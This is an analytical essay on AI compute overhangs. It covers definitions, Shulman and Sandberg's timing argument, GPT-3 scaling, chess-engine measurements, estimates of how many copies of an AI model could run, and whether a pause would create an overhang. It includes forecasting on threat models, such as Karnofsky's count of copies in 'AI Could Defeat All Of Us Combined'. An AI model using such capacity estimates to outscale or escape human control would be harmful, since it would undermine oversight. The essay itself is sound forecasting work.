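The idea is older than this definition. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagined that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove extremely hard to find. Once someone finds them, AIs could spread across the existing hardware and soon outnumber people. They called this a "computing overhang", a phrase Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had used in 2012. Bostrom also discussed overhangs in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which has a chapter on how quickly a human-level machine could become far more intelligent than people. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, he models the speed of improvement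 as effort divided by the difficulty of further gains. Buying hardware may be one of the easiest ways to improve, since it could enlarge a project by orders of magnitude.

A training overhang exists when developers could quickly make their largest training runs much bigger if they wished to and were allowed to. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo “compute overhang”*, proposed roughly this as the best standard meaning. The size of the overhang is the largest run a developer could complete on short notice, divided by the largest run so far. The notice must be short because, given enough time, any growing industry would seem to have an overhang. The ability to do a tenfold larger run counts as an overhang only if a developer could complete it in much less than the roughly 17 months that ordinary growth would take.

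An algorithmic overhang exists when undiscovered methods would get far more capability from existing hardware. Its size is the compute that current methods need for some result, divided by what the better methods would need. The modern version of this idea starts from AI systems that can do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether such systems could make AI dramatically more capable through software alone. A companion report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, measures the room for improvement as the distance to "effective limits" on how efficiently software can use compute. Even if that distance is long, progress in Forethought's model accelerates only if a parameter, r, is greater than 1. r is lower if good ideas quickly become harder to find, or if adding more researchers in parallel brings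 strongly diminishing returns.

One kind of overhang can change the size of another. A discovery that cuts the compute needed to run each copy tenfold lets the same chips run ten times as many copies, which turns an algorithmic overhang into a running overhang. Using up a training overhang can shrink the running overhang. If a training run with ten times the compute produces a network three times the size, each copy needs about three times the compute to run, and the same chips can run about a third as many copies.

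### The case for avoiding the term

Stein-Perlman recommended that people either avoid the term "compute overhang" or define it every time they use it. He had seen researchers use several definitions, and when he asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, their answers differed. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He considered this definition useless because how much hardware is enough depends on the training methods, and with arbitrarily good methods a developer could train human-level AI on very little. He added that forecasters should consider how much hardware a developer uses and how much it could use, rather than the world's total supply.

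One commenter replied that a narrower version of the idea is worth keeping. It may matter a great deal whether one or a few easily found insights would let someone build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities) with far less compute than the largest training runs so far. Unlike the version Stein-Perlman rejected, this one could be false, but it is harder to measure than the other kinds of overhang because nobody knows how difficult an undiscovered idea is to find.

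The same commenter suggested distinguishing between overhangs before and after AGI. A pre-AGI overhang exists if developers could find an algorithm that leads to AGI before they have scaled training to the largest size attainable at short notice. This would be the case if current methods could already produce AGI with less effort than a Manhattan Project, or if a realistic discovery would enable them to. A post-AGI overhang is the gap in intelligence between the first AGI and a better design that AI-assisted research might quickly find, trained with the same compute. The commenter first described it as a gap in compute, but corrected this after Stein-Perlman asked what the gap was between.

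The distinction is helpful because people disagree about when the rapid phase of AI progress begins. Bostrom discussed it as following AGI, while the researcher Paul Christiano expects it to start earlier. But the pre-AGI category combines training and algorithmic overhangs, and neither category includes the number of copies that existing chips could run, so writers still need to say what kind of overhang they mean as well as when it occurs.

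The brain is the usual evidence that human-level AI could run on very little hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares a data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a person, who uses about 100 watts, as much as a large light bulb. A 100-megawatt data centre therefore uses as much power as a million people. It is less efficient than they are only if it does less work than a million people would, so the comparison needs an estimate of how much work the data centre does.

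The comparison is clearer for training. A person who uses 100 watts for 20 years consumes about 17,500 kilowatt-hours. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling, would use about 100 million kilowatt-hours, or roughly 6,000 times as much. This comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began to learn, and it measures energy rather than operations. Brain cells are physically very different from transistors, and a program that imitated them on an H100 could lose much of their efficiency. The brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on little power, but not that today's chips could match it with so little. Its efficiency is a reason to expect a large algorithmic overhang, but doesn't provide an estimate of the size.

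### Shulman and Sandberg's argument about timing

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) used the running overhang to connect the date of human-level AI with how suddenly it would change the world. They started from a forecast by several AI researchers that cheap computers would exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades. The researchers thought software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. Critics usually objected that having fast hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the software.

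Shulman and Sandberg worked out what would follow if the critics were right. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised the reasoning, which has four premises:

1. Hardware keeps improving whether or not AI software makes progress.
2. The effective intelligence of a finished AI is proportional to the hardware available to it, because more hardware lets it run faster, in a larger version or in more copies.
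3. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as the best machine they can afford is able to run it. They have little computing power left for extra copies, and further growth has to wait for more hardware.
4. If software is the bottleneck, hardware improves past the level that human-level AI needs. When the software arrives, many copies can run immediately.

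A software bottleneck also delays AI, so AI should arrive gradually if it comes early and suddenly if it comes late. Suppose a dollar buys twice as much computing every 2.5 years, and a budget is just enough to run one copy of the AI when the hardware first becomes good enough. If the software comes ten years later, the same budget runs 16 copies, and with a 20-year delay it runs 256. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently that AI will arrive both late and smoothly.

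He considered the late, sudden case dangerous. After decades of disappointment, few societies would be prepared, and whoever made the breakthrough would have strong reasons to compromise on safety to stay ahead. Bostrom later listed similar problems with fast hardware progress, according to the guide *Superintelligence 27*. A larger overhang would leave less time to respond and give small, possibly less careful projects a better chance. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as one precaution but doubted anyone would want to.

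### Does hardware improve without AI progress?

In 2010 it was reasonable to assume that hardware would keep improving regardless of AI, because buyers of personal computers, phones and video games paid for most of the progress in chips. By late 2026 spending on AI was driving much of that progress. If AI stopped improving for a decade, companies would still buy chips to run their existing models, but they would have less reason to pay for ever larger clusters. The unused computing power that Shulman and Sandberg expected might therefore never build up.

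A shorter slump could still leave an overhang. If demand for AI collapsed after a boom, the installed chips would remain and new ones would probably get cheaper. If a breakthrough came a year or two into the slump, developers would have plenty of inexpensive hardware. Ten years into the slump, owners would have scrapped most of those chips and perhaps not replaced them all. When hardware purchases depend on demand for AI, an overhang can therefore shrink as the breakthrough takes longer to arrive, the reverse of what Shulman and Sandberg assumed.

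Their argument also treats hardware and software as separate bottlenecks, although each can partly make up for a lack of the other. A developer with poor algorithms can often get the same result by using more chips. One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion thought a project was unlikely to reach human level without already using a lot of hardware, since hardware is cheap and helpful. Another suggested that the ability to use the hardware might come all at once, for example if weaker systems couldn't read at all. That would make a sudden arrival possible, but the same participant admitted that the jump in ability would then need its own explanation.

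Progress since 2010 supports the objection. Sandberg found only a weak link between hardware and AI performance in many fields, and noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Since then, extra compute has improved neural networks much more reliably, as Mertens and colleagues found for the best language models. Developers have therefore used new hardware capacity as it became available, so less of it accumulates unused.

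Training a neural network takes far more compute than running one copy, so when training ends, the same chips can run many copies. *If Anyone Builds It* makes this point against the idea that racing ahead would prevent an overhang. An early, hardware-limited arrival can therefore come with a large running overhang too. Shulman and Sandberg's premise that few copies could run after an early arrival assumes that building an AI takes about as much compute as running it. That assumption fits brain emulation better, since a detailed simulation of a scanned human brain would need a lot of compute to run but no comparable training run.

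Sandberg's explanation of why software progress is slow also undermines the claim that more copies would bring proportionally more intelligence. He thought AI research depends on rare insights and on experiments that take time, so 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 working for ten. Thousands of AI copies would face the same limits if they took over the research. Running them faster would speed up their thinking, but they would still have to wait for experimental results.

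*Parallelization constraints could delay a technological…* argues that a technological explosion could be delayed even without a shortage of researchers, because research can also stall when nobody can divide and coordinate the work.

Its historical evidence points the other way from Sandberg's, since a lack of researchers and other inputs has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing the work. But if AI makes those inputs grow extremely fast, coordination could become the greater limit. A thousand copies of an AI may well speed up research, but probably by less than a thousand times.

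A late but gradual arrival is therefore easier to defend than Shulman and Sandberg thought. It could happen if demand for AI funds most new hardware and partly successful systems use that hardware along the way. A sudden late arrival would require a discovery that earlier systems hadn't come close to, at a time when suitable chips were plentiful.

### GPT-3 and the hundredfold jump

OpenAI's GPT-3 provided an early test of the training overhang. Soon after its release, Jones (2020) argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. He estimated that GPT-3 had cost $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. Any of them could afford $1 billion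 for a model 100 times larger.

Jones also expected compute to get cheaper than the $5 million estimate implied. That estimate was based on V100 chips costing $10,000 each and running at 30 trillion operations per second, without their tensor cores. Spreading the chips' price over a year gives about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. A $1,000 gaming card with tensor cores could in theory bring that down to $25, though he considered this a lower bound that real projects wouldn't reach. Altogether, he thought existing technology budgets could support runs 100 to 1,000 times larger in the very near term.

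The unused capacity was mostly in company budgets, because the supply of chips was a tighter limit than money. GPT-3 had needed about 500 GPU-years, and Jones estimated that the chips to train it in a year would make up about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. A run 100 times larger would have taken a whole quarter's sales. He recognised that several companies attempting this at once could exhaust the supply, and that manufacturers would struggle to increase production within months.

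Nine months later, no developer had announced a run close to 100 times larger. Jones called his own post "pretty 'shrill'" and now considered a hundredfold increase very unlikely within 18 months. He still believed that companies could pay for much larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than he had expected. He had also mistaken his own strong reaction to GPT-3 for a typical one. The writer Gwern had offered a similar explanation in the comments, arguing that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind didn't share OpenAI's belief that simple networks would keep improving with scale. By 2022, Gwern thought both had come much closer to sharing it.

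Much larger models did follow, but it took years. The table's compute estimate for GPT-3 comes from the same discussion, and its figures for later models are the ones given earlier.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Estimated compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 | $5 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 64 | $40 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 | $500 million |

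At fivefold growth a year, a 64-fold increase takes about 2.6 years, which is close to the time between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Training compute therefore followed its trend instead of jumping. Jones had expected a model 1,000 times larger to cost about $1 billion, which was roughly right, but he was wrong about how quickly companies would spend that money. By Stein-Perlman's definition, the 2020 gap was a training overhang only if "quickly" can mean several years.

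The cause of that gap has largely disappeared, since AI companies are now convinced that larger training runs are worth the money. A large new training overhang would need another cause, such as a legal pause on training while chip production continued.

### Chess on old computers

Researchers can measure an algorithmic overhang in chess in hindsight, because players have numerical ratings and old programs still run. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which had 480 chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software.

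He used Stockfish 8, a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. To simulate slower machines, he limited the number of positions it could examine, then had it play 10,000 games against slowed versions of itself and older programs. He measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a player with a 200-point advantage scores about three-quarters of the available points. Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850 when slowed to the speed of a 100-megahertz 486 processor from 1994. A desktop computer could therefore have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did, if the software had existed.

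Hippke (2021) revised the 1994 date in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using measurements of Stockfish's actual speed on old machines instead of general processor ratings. In the new results, Stockfish reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, while ordinary PC programs of the time didn't reach it until about 2006, which reduced the gap from around 15 years to 10. Matching speeds to years is still uncertain by a factor of a few for older machines. In a comment, Hippke added that the original experiment gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. On the other hand, programmers could probably have made Stockfish faster by adapting it to the old processors.

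The second study also shows how the benefit of better software depends on hardware. These are some of the ratings Hippke measured:

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

Cutting the largest search eightfold lowers the program's rating by only 62 points, while a fourfold cut among the smallest searches lowers it by 536. Even excellent software plays badly on a slow enough machine. Hippke estimated the overhang in chess at two to three orders of magnitude of compute and guessed that future programs wouldn't push it beyond three.

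He also tried the reverse experiment. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish beat the old program Rebel 6 in all 1,000 games. The result confirms that the newer software is better, but a match in which one side wins every game can't show by how much.

Chess programmers used up this overhang gradually. The best PC programs improved over decades, from a rating of 1,631 in 1984 to beyond the best humans by about 2005. Faster computers helped developers improve the software, because developers test changes by playing thousands of games. In 1997 the hardware for a champion-level home computer existed, but programmers still lacked much of the knowledge needed to use it.

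Neural chess programs adapt less well to slow machines than conventional programs do. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network to judge positions, reached about 3,000 points on a 200-megahertz Pentium, but Stockfish reached the same level with about half as much compute. When time is short, a conventional program can examine fewer positions. A neural program also has a minimum amount of work per position, because it has to run its network for each one it judges, and ordinary processors are slow at the multiplications involved. If the network is too large for the machine's memory, the program may not run at all.

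The same problem affects estimates of how many copies of a powerful AI could run. A model with a trillion weights stored as 8-bit numbers takes up a terabyte, so it needs at least 13 H100s just to fit in memory. The world's laptops and phones can together do a great deal of arithmetic, but most of it is of little use for such a model. Hippke concluded that if AGI depends on specialised hardware, the vast stock of older computers can't contribute to an overhang.

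### Which overhangs are possible in late 2026

During the shortage of late 2026, no large stock of AI chips is sitting idle. A running overhang is still possible because it depends on hardware that owners can divert from other uses. The developer of a much better system could move chips from its older models to the new one, and could probably outbid other companies for more. At first, though, it could use only the chips it already had, and even OpenAI has only a small share of the world's chips.

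A training overhang is also possible, but it would probably be modest, because experiments and paying customers already use most of the chips a larger training run would need.

The number of chips doesn't determine whether an algorithmic overhang exists. Past gains in efficiency don't show how much improvement remains. Hippke could measure the overhang in chess only because the better software already existed. The chip shortage gives developers a stronger reason to look for more efficient methods, but leaves their researchers fewer chips to test them on.

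## How many copies of a new system could run

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the chips used to train one powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. That would be a very large running overhang. A simple calculation supports the claim but leaves out most of what makes text expensive to generate.

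### From training compute to copies

A language model with N weights does about 2N operations for each token it handles, one multiplication and one addition per weight. In training, the computer also has to work out how to adjust every weight, which takes about 4N more. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and the same amount of computing could generate three times as many tokens as the model trained on:

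tokens = 6ND / 2N = 3D

The parameter count, N, cancels out, so the number of copies doesn't depend on the model's size. Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens for 100 days. In the next 100 days the same chips could generate 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.2 million a second. If each copy works at 10 tokens a second, that is about 520,000 copies. Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts at around 380 words a minute, or a little over 8 tokens a second. The number of copies rises with the amount of training data and falls with the length of the training run, because a longer run needs fewer chips.

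*Counting AGIs* describes a similar calculation for GPT-4 by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He assumed that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which requires chips delivering 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and that the model uses 10^12 FLOP per token. Those chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies running at 10 tokens a second each. Davidson assumed that each later generation would have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data, so the chips used to train GPT-5 would run 3 million copies of it, and those used to train GPT-6 would run 30 million. OpenAI hasn't kept to the growth he assumed, since GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

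### Corrections to the arithmetic

The calculation assumes that chips generate text as efficiently as they train. Training reaches about 40% of a chip's rated speed, whereas Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for generating text. At 10%, the chips in the example would run 130,000 copies instead of 520,000. Serving many users at once raises efficiency, but each user adds a KV cache that the chip has to fetch again for every token it writes. This cache holds intermediate results for all the text the model is working with.

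Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that when Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model, generates text, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic, however many users share the chips. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that memory can also fill up before it reaches its top speed, leaving both the arithmetic circuits and the memory connection partly idle.

Operators recover some of the loss. Running a model with 8-bit numbers after training it with 16-bit ones roughly doubles the speed. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, which raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

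Agents also read far more than they write. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, if it read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it wrote. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical for coding agents, they could write 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million. This 40-fold drop is close to a worst case, because Epoch AI assumed that the model had to read every request from scratch. Agents mostly reread text they have already processed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reported that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, came from cached prompts. Reusing a cache saves arithmetic, but the cache still takes up memory.

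Newer hardware handles long contexts better. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI's index of inference performance assumes 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones per request. On that index, one GB300 matches eight H200s, a much bigger gain than in rated speed. In a test with the model Kimi K3, though, the GB300 delivered only about half the throughput the index predicts.

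Kimi K2.6 is a sparse model that uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights on each token. For such a model, N is the number of weights used per token in both training and inference, so the answer is still 3D. Sparsity can even raise the number of copies. If a model uses a third as many weights per token, the same training budget lets its developer train it on three times as much text, and the developer's chips can then run three times as many copies. But the weights that a token doesn't use still take up memory.

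The 6ND formula covers only pre-training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training to develop Grok 4. Doubling training compute doubles the number of copies a developer can run afterwards if it uses twice as many chips, but leaves that number unchanged if it uses the same chips for twice as long. Reinforcement learning also has low utilisation, so it needs more chips than the operation count suggests and tends to increase the overhang.

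The number of tokens a model needs for each task matters more than any of this. Using tests by METR, an AI evaluation group, Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinking for an hour gets through about 30,000. At 10 tokens a second, a copy of GPT-5 would need between 3 and 28 hours to complete one of these tasks.

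The table applies these corrections to the original example, one after another.

| Step | Tokens per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 5.2 million | 520,000 copies |
| Utilisation of 10% instead of 40% | 1.3 million | 130,000 copies |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 2.6 million | 260,000 copies |
| 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000 | 0.8 million | 78,000 copies |
| 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work | 0.8 million | Work of 2,800 to 28,000 people around the clock |

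Long contexts are one reason for low utilisation, so these steps overlap and the table may correct too much. Even so, the arithmetic overstates the amount of human work by a factor of roughly 20 to 200.

This example is small by the standards of late 2026. If the model uses 500 billion weights per token, 13,000 H100s could complete the training run in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 130 times as many. Running on all of those chips, the same model could do the work of 360,000 to 3.6 million people working around the clock, or three times as many people working eight hours a day. The overhang is large mainly because the developer has many more chips than it used to train the model.

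### Published estimates

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky calculated that the compute used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year each. He took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute powerful AI will need. If training takes 10^30 FLOP and one copy runs on 10^14 FLOP/s, the training compute could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The result is so large mainly because the assumed training run is 2,000 times the size of Grok 4's. Grok 4's training compute could run only about 160,000 such copies for a year. Karnofsky also assumed that each copy runs on a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate.

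Epoch AI started from an existing model instead. It estimated that in late 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for inference and that GPT-5 took 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Estimates of ChatGPT's traffic gave about 20 trillion. Dividing a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day by the 240,000 tokens a person thinks in an eight-hour day gives 80 million workers. Dividing the same 19 trillion by the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for a day's worth of METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A method that assumes each worker needs as much compute as the brain, taken to be 10^15 FLOP/s, gives only about 100,000.

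These workers can do only the tasks the model can do. Epoch AI's estimate measures how much work OpenAI's hardware could support, but it is little help in estimating how many jobs GPT-5 could take over.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), published with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, estimates how many AI researchers a leading company could run. It bases the estimate on memory bandwidth instead of FLOP and assumes that the company would use 6% of its compute to run them. The company would run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in the first quarter of 2027, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the last quarter. Their total output would equal that of about 7 million and 26 million copies, respectively, running at 10 tokens a second. Dean's summary gives a higher forecast for the end of 2027, a million copies at 50 times human speed, which would take about 2.6 times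 the output in his detailed forecast. Both versions depend on the company designing its own specialised inference chip, and on the average model shrinking from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion while becoming far more capable.

Dean also shows why the number of copies means little without their speed. He considers 1,000 of these future chips running a model with 10 trillion weights. With one instance on each chip and 440 users sharing each instance, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. For maximum speed, the company could instead spread each instance over ten chips and let only ten users share it, which would give 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but the chips together would produce only about a fifteenth as much text. A company would accept that loss only for work it can't split up, such as a long chain of reasoning in which each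 step depends on the last.

The newest estimate, by Jason Li in October 2026, covers the whole world. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. A developer with 10% to 15% of that memory, which was OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could run 3 million to 26 million agents on frontier models.

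| Estimate | Hardware | What one copy or worker needs | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Compute from a 10^30 FLOP training run | 10^14 FLOP/s | About 300 million for a year |
| Davidson | GPT-4's training chips | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 7 million |
| Dean, end of 2027 | 6% of the leading company's compute | 430 tokens a second | 600,000 |
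| Epoch AI, 2026 | All AI memory shipped through 2027 | A frontier-model agent | 33 to 171 million |

Direct measurements may soon replace some of these assumptions. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, now replays recorded sessions of coding agents on real hardware to measure how many agents the hardware can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

### Spending more compute at run time

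A developer can get better results from a trained model by using more compute each time it runs. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, attempt a problem many times, or check and revise its answer. Ord cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in run-time compute improves performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The gains often level off after run-time compute has grown by a few factors of ten. They are largest for problems whose answers a computer can check, such as some mathematics and programming.

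AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, shows how strong the effect can be. Its neural network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, was rated 3,055 Elo points, about the level of the best human players. When the program ran the same network thousands of times to search through possible moves, it was rated 5,185.

How a developer should divide spending between training and inference depends on how often people will use the model. Suppose the developer spends T on training and R on each of n tasks, and a tenfold rise in R improves performance as much as a tenfold rise in T. Performance then depends on T × R, and the cheapest way to reach a given level is to make T equal to nR, which splits the budget evenly between training and inference. If a tenfold rise in R is worth only a threefold rise in T, inference should get about a third of the budget. In both cases,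 a developer with a few very hard problems should spend much more on each problem than a developer with a billion users should spend on each task.

The number of copies also depends heavily on how each agent uses its extra compute. In *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check*, Lee Soo-hwa describes an experiment at the Korean university KAIST with a model from Meta. An agent that repeatedly reviewed and revised its answers used 136.5 times as much GPU energy as an ordinary chatbot reply. Exploring several solutions at once took less than half that energy and raised accuracy from 67% to 82%. The same column cites research in which token use varied 30-fold when one model worked on the same problem repeatedly, so an operator may not know in advance how many copies its chips can support.

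### Would the first powerful systems be expensive and rare?

Ord argues that if developers reach human-level AI by spending more at run time, the first systems will be expensive and few in number. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once, or the same number at 1% of the speed. A developer also couldn't easily fund more copies with profits from the first ones, since they might cost more than the people they replaced. Policymakers and safety researchers could therefore study the system before it had much effect on the economy.

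Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10. If the AI used ten times as much compute at run time, it would cost $10 to $100, which is still competitive for many tasks. With 100 times as much, it would cost $100 to $1,000, and most companies would be better off with the engineer.

Evidence on whether agents are already heading that way is mixed. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that the well-known charts of AI systems completing increasingly long tasks leave out the cost. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises his finding as that the cost may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found instead that for tasks each frontier model completes half the time, the cost relative to a human's had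 not risen from one model to the next. Even when it capped AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every three months.

Redwood's result is good evidence that higher spending per task hasn't driven recent progress, at least on the tasks METR uses. It doesn't rule out that the first human-level system will be expensive to run. If a developer can get ahead of the trend by spending 100 times as much on each task, it may well do so for its most valuable work. Human-level AI would then arrive earlier than the trend implies, but in small numbers.

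Falling prices limit how long that period can last. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a system that costs 100 times too much to deploy widely becomes affordable after about 21 months. The wait could be longer if the capability needs a very large model, or shorter if the system helps researchers cut costs.

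Distillation could shorten the wait further. Ord describes how a developer can use extra run-time compute to get better answers from a model, train a new model to give those answers directly, and then repeat the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, and its final network could play at about the level of human champions without search, though it was still more than 2,000 Elo points weaker than with search. When Ord wrote in October 2025, no laboratory had visibly done the same with language models, and he thought the process might stall early or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming.

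### The size of the running overhang

Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million workers was based on compute equivalent to 480,000 H100s. The same method gives about 25 million workers for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The table shows how this number changes with how much compute the new system needs to run.

| Assumption about the new system | Digital workers on 1.7 million H100 equivalents |
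|---|---|
| Costs as much to run as GPT-5 | 25 million |
| Uses ten times as many weights per token | 2.5 million |
| Needs 100 times the run-time compute per task | 250,000 |
| Both of the above | 25,000 |
| 100 times the run-time compute, after costs fall 13-fold | 3.2 million |

Epoch AI's estimate could be off by more than a factor of ten in either direction, and that uncertainty applies to every row. OpenAI's fleet has grown since the end of 2025, but existing customers and experiments would still need many of the chips, so the number of copies on the first day would probably be a fraction of these figures.

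Even 25 million workers would be less than 1% of the world's working-age population, so a single developer's hardware couldn't replace most human labour at once. AI research is a much smaller field. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier developers together employ around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. If the new system could do the researchers' work at GPT-5's running cost, a tenth of the fleet would add 2.5 million researchers. In the most expensive case it would add 2,500, and the developer might gain more by using those chips for experiments.

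## Whether pausing AI development would build up an overhang

A developer with enough chips to run millions of copies of a model could also use them for a much larger training run. Opponents of pausing AI development fear that a pause would let such capacity build up, and that AI would leap ahead once the pause ended. Their argument has five premises:

1. A pause stops developers from carrying out larger training runs.
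2. Chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime.
3. The pause ends suddenly.
4. Developers then quickly get back to roughly where they would have been without it.
5. A fast jump in capability is more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years.

In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that building AGI sooner would probably slow the rise from AGI to far more capable systems, because less unused compute would have accumulated. People would then have more time to understand each system and adapt to it. Altman had a commercial interest in building AGI soon, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

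Nora Belrose, a researcher then at the AI research group EleutherAI, made a fuller case that September. She argued that safety researchers learn mainly by working with real models, and that they had made little progress when they could only theorise about powerful ones. A pause would put them back in that position for the next generation of models. She also expected any realistic pause to restrict training but not chip production, so when it ended, developers would move through several generations of models with little time to test any of them.

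Matthew Barnett, another critic of pausing, counted a compute overhang among the foreseeable drawbacks of a brief pause, but he worried more that a pause would turn into an indefinite ban. A critic can hold both worries as alternatives. However, an overhang can cause a sudden jump only if the pause ends, so the jump becomes less likely as a permanent ban becomes more likely.

### Catching up or staying behind

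In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of what follows a pause. In the catch-up model, the level developers could reach keeps rising during the pause, and they catch up to it as soon as they can train freely again. In the delay model, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind where it would have been. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

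To think about the difference, he suggests imagining a training run in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 used. If the result would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute is what matters, and developers can catch up by using more of it. At the 2.8-fold yearly algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, four years of better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 60. GPT-4's compute in 2018 would therefore have achieved only as much as about 3 × 10^23 FLOP with 2022 methods, which is roughly what GPT-3 used. By this estimate, compute alone would have left the 2018 model far short of GPT-4, so the effect of a pause depends heavily on whether research on algorithms continues during it.

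Experience with smaller training runs also helps developers. Stein-Perlman expects a 10^28 FLOP run to go better if the developer completed a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. Better models speed up later progress by bringing in revenue, investors, skilled staff and user data, and by helping with research. A pause on new models weakens all of these effects. Alarming capabilities can slow progress by turning the public against AI, but he judges that the feedback speeds it up overall. Full catch-up after a pause is therefore less realistic than the simple model implies. The slow growth of training runs after GPT-3, when large companies could already afford far bigger ones, also suggests that catch-up would be incomplete.

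### Looking for an overhang in other technologies

The researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases of catch-up, in which a technology's clear upward trend was halted by an outside cause such as a war or a law, and rapid growth then returned it to the old trend as better inputs became available. He went through several hundred graphs, mainly from 21 case studies of possible sudden advances and a database with 135 entries on the cost and output of technologies.

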